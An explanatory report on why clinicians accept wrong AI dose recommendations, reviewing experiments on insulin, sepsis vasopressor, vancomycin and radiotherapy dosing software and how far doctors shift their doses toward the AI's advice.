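# Why surgeons and other clinicians accept wrong AI dose recommendations, and what uncertainty displays and second signatures achieve

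## How an AI dose recommendation reaches a patient

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, an alert or a dose. A dose recommendation is the amount or rate of a drug, or of radiation, that the software proposes for that patient. Hospitals have used such programs for insulin since the 1980s, and pharmacists now use them for antibiotics and some drugs that suppress the immune system. A clinician almost always has to approve the dose before anyone gives it. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one exception, a pilot in Utah in which software processes prescription renewals on its own.

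Clinicians who approve an AI dose recommendation are checking a number the software produced. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes this as a change from decision-maker to reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter" for the software's mistakes. How well clinicians can catch these mistakes depends a good deal on what they can see and on how the software arrived at the number.

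### From the record to the bedside

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes is in hospital and needs insulin. He weighs 80 kg, but on admission somebody guessed his weight and typed 100 kg. The ward's software starts patients on half a unit of insulin per kilogram per day (a rule simplified for this example). It calculates correctly from the recorded weight and recommends 50 units a day, a quarter more than the 40 it would have recommended for his actual weight.

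Wrong inputs are not rare. *Determinants of reliability of self-reported height and weight* compared doses of enoxaparin, an anticoagulant dosed by weight, calculated from patients' reported weights and from calibrated scales. At 1.5 mg per kilogram, the reported weights would have given 121 patients (17%) too little and 559 too much. The average underdose was 2.3 mg, but the largest was 54 mg. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* found that the infusion doses in one paediatric unit's electronic record matched bedside recordings only about 31% of the time, mostly because entries were missing. Heparin orders were among the more accurate. Many hospitals still keep glucose values and insulin doses on handwritten charts, which *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)*, a German-language guidance document, describes as often hard to read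 and open to copying errors.

The prescriber is usually the first person to see the recommendation. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at three Shanghai hospitals in which software read patient data from the hospital's system and proposed insulin doses for the next 24 hours. Physicians reviewed and confirmed the doses on their morning rounds. A physician on rounds has the patient, the record and the proposed dose in view. If the software proposes 50 units for a man recorded as weighing 100 kg, she can ask him whether he is eating and compare the dose with what he took at home. In this report, verification means checking a recommendation against information other than the recommendation itself. If the recorded weight is wrong, it doesn't help much to judge that 50 units is plausible for a 100-kg man, but weighing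 him would reveal the error.

A pharmacist may be the next person to handle the recommendation, or the first. Alghanem, Downes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 190 clinicians, about three-quarters of them pharmacists, for *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*. Nearly all (97%) recommended or decided dose adjustments, but only 40% wrote orders. So the person who works out a dose is often not the one who signs for it, and the signer may have only the result. Pharmacists can see the order, the recorded weight and the laboratory results, though many work away from the bedside. They do catch input errors. In one incident report in *Seeking systems-based facilitators of safety and healthcare resilience*, a pharmacist traced an excessive dose of low-molecular-weight heparin to an estimated weight.

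The nurse who gives the dose is normally the last professional who can stop it. Some information arrives too late to help. In one incident in the same collection, a message that the patient had already received his heparin appeared only after a member of staff had given a second dose and signed for it. Giving the dose can also introduce new errors. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* lists wrong infusion rates, incomplete labels and staff not using drug libraries (the pump's stored drug settings). The patient may know his own weight and will often feel a low blood sugar, but rarely sees the recommendation. Ying and colleagues kept their patients unaware of whether software or a senior physician had set their insulin doses.

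Several people therefore look at the same dose, but they provide several checks only if each goes back to the source data (an independent check) rather than just looking at a figure that a colleague has already approved (a primed check). This distinction matters a great deal for second signatures.

### Four kinds of dosing software

The oldest tools, such as GlucoTab, an Austrian system for insulin dosing on hospital wards, apply fixed rules. According to *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*, GlucoTab calculates a starting daily dose from age, kidney function and body weight, and assigns half to slow-acting background insulin and half to fast-acting insulin before meals. It bases later suggestions on glucose readings from the past 24 hours, and a physician confirms the daily total once a day. GlucoTab carries the European CE mark. Its American counterpart, Glucommander,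 is authorised by the Food and Drug Administration, and according to *Digital Decision Support for Perioperative Care of Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* it lets the clinician choose either a personalised starting dose or a weight-based multiplier. These are established products, but handwritten charts are common, which suggests that many wards do without them.

A clinician who knows a fixed rule can redo the sum by hand, which makes the dose easier to check but does not show that it is safe. *From correct arithmetic to clinical safety* points out that fluid protocols for children branch by condition, so a child with sepsis needs different treatment from one with severe malnutrition. It also notes that a calculator can reproduce a published protocol's arithmetic perfectly even if no one has shown the calculator to be safe.

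Pharmacokinetic models estimate how fast a particular patient clears a drug from the blood. The common version is Bayesian: the software starts from the clearance typical of earlier patients with similar characteristics, then revises that estimate when the laboratory measures a drug level. The main use is vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. At steady state, a patient's exposure over 24 hours equals the daily dose divided by the clearance. *P-1789. Implementation of Pathogen Independent Model Informed Precision AUC-based Dosing of Vancomycin* (Gundlach, Surat and colleagues, 2025) gives the target exposure as 400 to 600 mg·h/L. Suppose the software first estimates a clearance of 4 litres an hour, so a daily dose of 2,000 mg gives an exposure of 500. A blood sample then shows a higher drug level than predicted, and the software lowers its estimate to 3 litres an hour. The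 same dose would now give 667, which is above the target, so the software recommends 1,500 mg to bring the exposure back to 500. When it revises the estimate, the software weighs the new sample against the earlier estimate according to how uncertain each is, which makes the result harder to reproduce on paper.

This kind of software is in routine but limited use. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) found 15 studies of everyday use, all from 2020 onward and 11 of them on vancomycin. Clinicians mostly ran the software after a blood level had come back, and pharmacists commonly interpreted the output. Gundlach's hospital in Würzburg has adopted the approach for all vancomycin given by injection or infusion. In the survey by Alghanem and colleagues, 102 of the 190 respondents used such software. Alghanem and colleagues recruited them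 through professional societies for pharmacy and pharmacology, so the share among clinicians generally is probably lower.

A reinforcement learning program instead treats care as a sequence of states (the patient's readings), actions (the doses) and rewards (how well the patient does), and searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Because developers can't experiment freely on patients, the program nearly always learns from old records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes one such model, GLUCOSE, which proposes hourly insulin doses after heart surgery. To test it, two senior endocrinologists wrote down the doses they would have chosen for a small set of past patients. In the internal test, the model's doses differed from theirs by 0.9 units on average, while the doses patients had actually received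 differed by 1.97. At an outside site, the two figures were closer, at 1.90 and 2.24 units. The endocrinologists could see each patient's whole course, including what happened later. No patient received a dose from the model in this comparison, so it measured agreement with experts, not patient outcomes.

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, judges most reported progress to be "far from routine intervention", partly because the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the record captures only in part. A model can also score well on average over old records but do worse for some groups of patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a related kind of model, which ranks combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs by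 predicted mortality, on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its choices scored better than the original clinicians' choices. In two of the four groups of complex cases examined, its advantage fell significantly and the estimates slightly favoured the clinicians.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce a dose as they produce any other text, by predicting likely next words. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six free chatbots three difficult antibiotic cases, all involving patients with failing kidneys, between July and September 2025. On average, 63% of the answers agreed with the team's own reading of the literature, ranging from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, which is built on medical literature. When asked the same question again, some chatbots changed the daily dose severalfold, in the worst case by 1,000%. Claude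 worked through suitable equations for a 10-kg child but then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, while the consensus was 800 to 1,200 mg. A hurried reader might have seen the equations and stopped there. Newer models may do better, and three cases are very few, but these chatbots remain experimental as dosing tools, even though any clinician with a browser can consult one.

Some systems fall outside all four groups. The Shanghai insulin program, a machine-learning model trained on hospital records, has been tested in a randomised trial but has no published record of routine use. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* warns that "AI-assisted" covers different methods even within insulin dosing. A finding about trust in one method may not hold for another.

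### Why a dose is harder to check than a diagnosis

Most research on wrong AI advice in medicine concerns diagnosis, where a patient either has a disease such as pneumonia or does not. Doses lie on a continuous scale. A physician who prefers 40 units when the AI recommends 50 can sign for either dose or for something in between. If she signs for 45, it is unclear whether she has accepted the advice. Researchers therefore need to measure how far physicians move toward the recommended dose, known as the weight of advice, as well as count how often they accept or reject it.

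The room for error can also be small. For vancomycin, the top of the target range is only one and a half times the bottom. Heparin, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding, has a similar range. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* gives a target of 60 to 100 seconds on the usual clotting test, with a new blood sample every four to six hours. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose within hours, while too little leaves it high.

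Often nobody knows the right dose when a clinician has to sign for it. Guidelines for heparin differ on the first dose, the rate and the timing of tests. Hambrick and colleagues note that experts on antibiotic dosing often give a range instead of a single dose. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, critical care physicians working without AI chose on average 7.7 different treatments for the same case, out of 14 to 16 possible ones, and matched the best options of a five-expert panel 47% of the time. The next glucose reading or clotting test will show whether a dose was roughly right, but it comes after the signature. Until then, the clinician can check the inputs and consider whether the dose makes sense for this patient, but a moderately wrong dose will often pass both checks.

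### Accepting advice and accepting wrong advice

The physician confirms 50 units for the man who weighs 80 kg. This is a commission error, because she acted on wrong advice. She would make an omission error if the man stopped eating the next day and she left the dose alone because the software, which has no data on meals, issued no warning. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) uses both terms for the forms that automation bias takes.

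Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than the available evidence warrants, and not every commission error involves it. If the false weight was the only one on file and the man was already asleep under a blanket, confirming 50 units may have been a reasonable decision based on a bad input. It was automation bias if the physician could see that the man weighed far less than 100 kg, or had a lower weight from last month's clinic letter, and signed because the number came from the software. AHRQ distinguishes this from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right, such as when a physician stops opening the weight field after months of sound recommendations.

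Over-acceptance is a plainer term for the physician's mistake. She accepted a recommendation that she should have rejected or changed, and the term leaves open why. The opposite is under-reliance, which would occur if a nurse corrected the weight and the software then recommended a suitable 40 units, but the physician cut the dose to 25 for fear of low blood sugar, leaving the man's glucose high for another day. Clinicians do override insulin software without good reason. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, a 2017 intensive care trial, counted 147 major overrules of the software and classed only 14 as justified.

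A high acceptance rate alone does not show that clinicians accept too much advice. Physicians in the Shanghai trial adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. Patients on the software's doses spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% for patients on doses set by senior endocrinologists. That result met the trial's standard for being no worse, and neither group had severe hypoglycemia. If most of the advice was good, physicians were mostly right to accept it. The trial covered five days on specialist wards and excluded patients who had surgery during their stay, so it does not show whether the same habit would be safe on a surgical ward. *Glucose control in intensive care*, a 2014 study, found a similar acceptance rate. Users in two European intensive care units followed 98.2% of 3,285 insulin recommendations, and when they overruled the software they nearly always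 chose a lower dose.

An overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of bias. If two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, staff who sign everything have an acceptance rate of 100%, while staff who sign the 990 sound ones and correct the rest have a rate of 99%. The rates are almost the same, although staff on the first ward let through every wrong dose and staff on the second let through none. Measuring bias requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and counting how often staff accepted those. Ying and colleagues had no reason to plant wrong doses in a treatment trial, so their 98.9% acceptance rate cannot show whether physicians would have caught one. Sivaraman and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier work on AI for sepsis treatment, which either tested the software without clinicians or measured acceptance without regard to the quality of the advice.

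## How far clinicians move their doses toward the AI's

The physician who prefers 40 units of insulin, sees a recommendation of 50 and signs for 45 has gone halfway to the software's dose. The weight of advice expresses that movement as a fraction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Hers is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. A clinician who ignores a recommendation scores 0, and one who adopts it exactly scores 1.

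### Reading the weight of advice

Several of the dosing experiments concern sepsis, in which an infection can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The most common vasopressor is noradrenaline, which a pump delivers at a rate measured in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). Suppose a doctor would start a patient on 0.10 mcg/kg/min, the software recommends 0.30, and she then sets the pump to 0.18. She has moved 0.08 of the 0.20 between her rate and the software's, so her weight of advice is 0.4.

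A weight of 0.4 can produce a harmless change in dose or a dangerous one. If the software had recommended 0.12, that weight would have taken her to 0.108, which is hardly a change. If it had recommended 1.00, she would have gone to 0.46, more than four times her first rate, and could have harmed the patient despite rejecting most of the advice. The weight also doesn't show whether she was right to move. If the patient needed 0.18, going 40% of the way was better than either ignoring the software or obeying it.

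Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the fraction's denominator is zero. This can happen when the clinician and the software share an error. A physician who works from the same false body weight of 100 kg as the software will also arrive at 50 units of insulin, so the measure has no value for a case in which someone should have caught the mistake. Near-agreement can inflate the score. A doctor who starts at 0.29, sees advice of 0.30 and settles on 0.32 scores 3, although she barely moved.

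A mean weight of 0.5 can mean either that every doctor moved halfway to the AI's dose or that half adopted it and the rest ignored it. In the second case, if the AI's dose was wrong, half the patients receive the full error. The measure also requires a first estimate, which clinicians on a ward have little reason to write down, so the evidence comes mainly from experiments.

### Doses for simulated sepsis patients, with and without AI

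The largest experiment with exact doses measured how much AI advice changed prescriptions, but not the weight of advice for each doctor. For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) recruited 86 intensive care doctors, 31 of them consultants. Each doctor worked through 16 sepsis cases on a computer, the first four as practice, and chose fluid and vasopressor rates for the next hour. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning program trained on the records of 17,083 patients.

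The doctors saw only the clinical data for some patients. For others, they also saw one of three things: the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's two doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation (the five patient characteristics that ranked highest in the software's classification). Every doctor worked under all four conditions, but with different patients in each. Nagendran and colleagues could therefore compare the doses that different doctors gave the same patient with and without each kind of information.

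| Information added | Shift in fluid (ml/h) | p-value | Shift in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's doses changed what doctors prescribed, and the explanation had no detectable further effect. The shifts are absolute, so 50 ml more and 50 ml less both count as 50 ml. Because increases and decreases can't cancel out, two groups of doctors with identical information would also have differed by some amount, and chance probably accounts for part of the 90 ml shift.

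It is less clear that doctors listen to an AI more than to their colleagues. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted their prescriptions not much less than seeing the AI's, and the tests compared each condition with no added information rather than with each other. The advice also differed in content, since the colleagues' doses were real prescriptions shown as a spread, while the AI gave a single number that was often some distance from normal practice.

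The result for vasopressors is less certain than the one for fluid. *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022), an earlier abstract on the same experiment, reported a significant effect of AI advice on fluid but not on vasopressors. It covered 85 doctors and 16 patients, compared with 86 and 24 in the full paper. The vasopressor result needs repeating because it changed with the data or the analysis, and because Nagendran and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

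Doctors' opinions of AI did not predict how close they stayed to its doses. Asked afterwards how likely they were to use such a system, on a scale from 1 to 5, trainees averaged only 2.55 and consultants 2.16, although their prescriptions had just shifted towards the AI's. Years of experience made no difference to how closely doctors followed the AI on fluid, and almost none on vasopressors. These data give little reason to expect that more sceptical or senior doctors will be immune to the software's advice.

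None of this is evidence of automation bias, because nobody classified the recommendations as right or wrong. A doctor who moved a dose 90 ml toward the AI's may have made the prescription better or worse.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Some of the same researchers then ran a study that included deliberately bad AI advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, into a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a member of the research team. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The doctor examined the patient, prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion, if they were senior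 themselves). A screen then showed the AI's doses, and the doctor answered the same questions again.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. The doses were safe in 152 trials and unsafe in 76, where unsafe meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation sharply raised the vasopressor for a patient with leaky, infected heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Every doctor saw a safe recommendation first, to build some trust. The doctors believed the software was real and had done well on old records, but knew nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

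At the end of each trial, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract instead compares 92% of unsafe recommendations rejected with 29% of safe ones. The 92% also counts doctors who let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% appears to count only recommendations that doctors stopped. The 83% is therefore the better figure to compare with the 29%. Doctors failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about 6 of these they did not ask for a senior opinion either.

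Festor's doctors stopped 83% of the dangerous doses, but also about 29% of the sound ones. If doctors on a real ward did the same with 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, they would stop about 8 wrong doses and 287 sound ones. A hospital would be unlikely to keep software that its doctors overruled so often, and physicians in the Shanghai insulin trial rejected only about 1% of recommendations. Festor's doctors may have been much warier because a third of the advice they saw was dangerous and because the researchers asked them each time whether they would stop it. Doctors who have seen months of sound advice and aren't asked that question will probably catch fewer wrong doses.

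Two other features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. Recommending 50 units of insulin for a patient who needs 40 is a much subtler mistake. The doctors were also under no time pressure. Each patient took about seven minutes in rehearsals, but participants could take longer, and they had no other deteriorating patients to attend to.

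#### What happened to the doses

A doctor can stop an AI recommendation and still be influenced by it. Doctors changed at least one of their two doses in 105 of the 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's doses. The average shift was 80 ml/h for fluid and 0.01 mcg/kg/min for the vasopressor after safe advice, and 40 ml/h and 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it lay so far from what doctors normally do. That fits the fluid figures, but the vasopressor shift was eight times as large after unsafe advice as after safe advice. In the worked example, a shift of 0.08 took the doctor's dose from 0.10 to 0.18 mcg/kg/min.

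Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations in the weight of advice, which is the share of the way doctors move from their own dose toward the AI's. With so few doctors, this doesn't prove that the weights were equal, but if doctors move a similar share of the way toward a dose that is much further off, they change the prescription more. A doctor may also tell the researchers that she would stop a dangerous recommendation, and so be counted as a success, but still set the pump higher than she would have without it.

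#### Asking for a senior colleague

Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation. This rose to 57% after an unsafe recommendation and was 36% after a safe one, not significantly different from the initial 40%. Doctors whose doses moved most after unsafe advice also tended to be those who wanted a second opinion. In one scenario, the unsafe dose clearly shifted prescriptions overall, but the shift was no longer apparent among doctors who had not wanted a second opinion.

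Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for help far more often than senior doctors, in 70% of cases compared with 28%. Juniors either stopped the unsafe recommendation or asked for help in 94% of cases, and seniors in 91%. For stopping alone, the paper gives 79% for juniors and 83% for seniors, which does not fit its overall rate of 83%. Since it reports that 55% of the doctors were senior, the overall rate should be about 81%. The gap amounts to roughly one trial, but the difference between juniors and seniors is only a few trials and is not statistically significant.

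The experiment ended when the junior doctor requested a senior colleague, so nobody knows how many of the escalated recommendations a second doctor would have rejected. Festor and colleagues assume a second doctor would have rejected most of them. That is plausible for extreme doses, but a senior doctor in a real hospital would also see the AI's recommendation, and possibly the junior's adjusted dose, before giving an opinion, and could be influenced by them. Junior doctors also request a senior colleague more often than not, so a request is only a weak sign that a recommendation is wrong.

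#### The nurse's challenge

In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse then tried to change the doctor's mind about stopping the recommendation. She had three attempts, all from a script that touched on the technology's benefits and limits and on the legal position. In 36 of 38 cases the doctor did not budge. The other two, both juniors, had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation and now agreed to let it through. (The abstract describes this as persuading doctors to change their dose, but the nurse's target was the decision to stop.)

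Two out of 38 is too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the doctors had already made the right decision, so the challenge mainly tested whether a colleague could talk them out of it. We learn little from it about whether a nurse could talk a doctor out of accepting a dangerous dose, which is when a hospital would want her to speak up. Eye-tracking glasses, which half the doctors wore successfully, recorded no increase in looks back at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice.

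### Radiotherapy doses

Radiation oncologists also choose a dose on a continuous scale, often without a right answer to compare it with. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied a decision made partway through treatment, when scans and blood tests show how the tumour is responding and the clinician can raise or lower the remaining doses. The software, ARCliDS, uses reinforcement learning to recommend a dose per session. It also estimates, for each possible dose, the chances of controlling the tumour and of damaging healthy tissue.

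Nine clinicians reviewed eight patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians reviewed nine patients with liver cancer. These 17 evaluations produced 144 decisions but involved fewer than 17 people, because at least one clinician reviewed both groups. For each patient, the clinician first entered a dose without help. The program then showed its recommendation, and the clinician entered a dose again without being able to go back.

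Clinicians changed 41 of the 72 lung doses (57%) and 34 of the 72 liver doses (47%). One clinician changed all of their lung doses, and two changed none. One of those two wrote that, with several high-quality trials showing no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer, "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". The same clinician was more flexible about the liver. For one liver patient, they first chose 7 gray per session (the gray, Gy, is the unit of absorbed radiation), saw a recommendation of 4.2 and settled on 4. The weight of advice is 3 divided by 2.8, or about 1.07, slightly more than complete acceptance. But the clinician's written reason was the program's estimate that tumour control would be nearly the same at any dose, so the recommendation itself may not have been the main influence.

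Clinicians whose first dose was further from the AI's tended to change it more, and most changes went toward the AI's dose. The rank correlation between distance and change was 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. These correlations do not measure what share of the distance clinicians moved. If every clinician moved exactly a tenth of the distance, the correlation would be 1 and the weight of advice 0.1.

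These correlations may also overstate the AI's influence a little, because Niraula and colleagues subtract the first dose both from the AI's dose to get the distance and from the final dose to get the change. If a clinician enters an unusually low first dose through inattention, the AI's dose and the clinician's second dose will probably both be higher, even if the clinician ignores the AI. The study had no group that reconsidered each patient without seeing a recommendation, which would have shown how much of the correlation arises in this way. Clinicians' stated trust in each recommendation also correlated with how close their final dose was to it (0.59 and 0.70), but they gave the rating after seeing the recommendation and may have been describing a decision they had already made.

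Clinicians raised some doses and lowered others after seeing the advice, so comparing average doses before and after would have missed most of the changes. This is partly why tests on whole groups of decisions mostly found no significant difference. In lung cancer, about three-quarters of the changes were increases, which the program predicted would control more tumours and cause more complications. In liver cancer, about three-quarters were decreases.

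### Whether closer agreement means better doses

Niraula and colleagues also found that clinicians agreed with one another more closely after seeing the AI, as measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient. This is near 1 when clinicians give each patient the same dose and near 0 when their doses for one patient differ as much as doses for different patients. For a single clinician's dose, absolute agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.20 in lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 in liver cancer. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the increase is uncertain, and 0.20 is still poor agreement.

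When doctors all move toward the same recommended dose, their doses become more alike whether or not the recommendation is right. Hospitals often treat variation between doctors as a fault, and sometimes it is, but reducing it can also make the average dose worse. For example, two doctors might plan to start the same patient on noradrenaline at 0.05 and 0.25 mcg/kg/min. The software recommends 0.30, and each doctor moves 40% of the way toward it (a weight of advice of 0.4). Their new rates are 0.15 and 0.27, so the gap between them has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.12. If the patient needed 0.15, their average was right before they saw the advice and is now 0.21, which is 40% too high.

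Niraula and colleagues tried to judge quality with a score that multiplies the probability of controlling the tumour by the probability of avoiding complications. A perfect outcome scores 1. Among the doses that clinicians changed, the score for liver cancer rose by 0.0059 on average. For lung cancer the average rose by 0.0011, but the median fell by the same amount. They interpret this as an overall improvement, which seems generous for such small differences. The probabilities also came from ARCliDS, and the patients came from the data its developers had used to train it. A clinician who moves toward the program's preferred dose will tend to score better on the program's own estimates, so patients' actual outcomes are needed to tell whether the changes improved treatment.

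*Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* compared doses and outcomes in matched groups of fertility patients. Their clinicians chose the starting dose of gonadotropins, the hormones that stimulate the ovaries, with or without an AI tool. Doses were far more uniform with the tool, with a standard deviation of 16.2 units a day compared with 49.4 without it, after adjustment for patients' characteristics. Despite this closer agreement, the study found no sign that patients did better. Live births did not detectably differ, and there were slightly fewer pregnancies in the AI group. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real benefit or harm, and clinicians had not assigned patients to the tool at random.

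AI advice can also make doctors' doses vary more. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, prescriptions became more uniform when the recommendation was below the usual dose, but more varied when it was above. This happened whether doctors saw colleagues' doses or the AI's. Perhaps some doctors follow a suggestion to give more while others refuse. A hospital that buys dosing software to standardise treatment could find that doses vary more for some patients.

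### Partial acceptance can rescue weak advice

In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, five sepsis specialists rated every treatment option for six complex patients without seeing any AI output, which provided a standard of quality independent of the software. Then 228 physicians chose among those options. The options were categories, such as "up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor", so the results describe moves between categories rather than exact doses. One group of physicians saw the AI's top-ranked treatment.

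The AI performed poorly on these six patients. A physician who always followed its recommendation would have chosen one of the specialists' top-rated options 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI. Seeing the recommendation did not make physicians' choices worse and may have improved them, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

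Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% among those who had not seen it. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which looks like over-acceptance. But when the advice was poor, more physicians also chose a treatment one step away from it on the grid (38.8%, up from 25.5%), and these neighbouring treatments were much more often among the best options than more distant ones. Physicians tended to accept the AI's plan for fluid and adjust its plan for vasopressors. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

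So the same weight of advice, between 0 and 1, can come from a doctor who reconsidered the patient and found a better treatment or from one who moved partway toward a number she didn't believe. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, and the increase in neighbouring treatments under poor advice could have been chance (p = 0.09), so their account of why physicians did well is a hypothesis to test with exact doses.

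### Insulin, misclassified patients and language models

A small insulin experiment comes closer to ordinary prescribing. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to set doses for 40 past patients and compared these with the doses of a three-member expert panel. The clinicians were off by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 units when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw an explanation. Seeing the dose alone did not significantly improve their accuracy, but it significantly raised their confidence, from 7.18 to 7.79 out of 10.

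Practice may explain part of the improvement at the last step. The clinicians saw the same patients in every round, at least a week apart, first without AI, then with the dose, then with the explanation. They were not told that the cases were repeats, but some may have remembered them. The study also included no deliberately wrong doses. It measured how close clinicians came to the experts when the software was working normally, and in its "faulty" condition only the explanations were falsified.

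Software can also mislead clinicians about a dose without recommending one. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly sorted patients by their supposed sensitivity to a drug. Most of the physicians gave more doses to the patients labelled highly sensitive, then judged the drug more effective in them. Neither their attitude to AI nor their view of its reliability made a difference, which matches what Nagendran and colleagues found. The weight of advice can't measure this influence, because the physicians received a label and chose the amount themselves.

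No published experiment seems to have measured how far clinicians shift an exact dose after a large language model recommends one. Research on these models and dosing has mostly tested the models alone. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), for instance, presents DoseBench, a set of questions that checks whether models approve over-the-counter doses that break the dosing rules, or give a definite answer when they lack the information to decide. The nearest evidence about clinicians comes from other medical questions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's answer. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, giving up a correct answer in about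 one case in three.

These questions had a correct answer, and a physician either switched answers or didn't. With a dose, a physician can move partway toward the AI's recommendation, so the proportion who move at all could be higher and the average error smaller. This is a guess that has yet to be tested in an experiment.

Some evidence comes from real clinics, though it covers advice in general and not doses specifically. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes between July and September 2024. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the consultations, and 67 of these recommendations, more than half, appeared in the final record. Doctors in Festor's simulation let through 17% of the unsafe doses. The two figures aren't strictly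 comparable, because the Kenyan recommendations were presumably less extreme than doses designed to be dangerous, and some may have matched what the clinician already planned to do. But the Kenyan clinicians were seeing real patients and weren't asked after each one whether they wanted to stop the software.

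## Why clinicians accept wrong advice

A clinician may accept a harmful recommendation for several reasons. She may not have checked it, or may have checked it and missed the problem. She may have trusted a program that had been right all month, or had no better idea of her own. She may also have feared blame for overruling the software. These causes call for different remedies. For example, persuading staff to open the patient's record doesn't help those who open it and overlook the error.

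None of the experiments that best separate these causes asked clinicians to choose an exact dose. The closest ones involved prescribing alerts, deciding whether to treat a patient at all, and estimating a percentage from a microscope image. Most of the others concern diagnosis, so applying their findings to dosing is an inference.

### Checking less because the software is checking

The best evidence on checking comes from electronic prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of three or eight medicines to order, one of which was dangerous for that patient, for instance because the dose was wrong or it interacted with another drug. The students were supposed to leave out or correct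 the dangerous medicine and prescribe the rest.

For three of the nine patients, the students had no software to help them. For another three, the software worked and showed an alert when the student ordered the dangerous medicine. For the last three, it failed, showing no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alarm for a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

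| Software | Missed the dangerous medicine | Wrongly left out a safe medicine | Share of time spent reading the drug reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% | 34.0% |
| Working | 8.3% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Failing | 77.8% | 64.3% | 26.6% |

Students working without software missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines. Software that worked correctly prevented most of those errors. When the software failed, students did much worse than with no software at all, because they overlooked dangers they would otherwise have caught.

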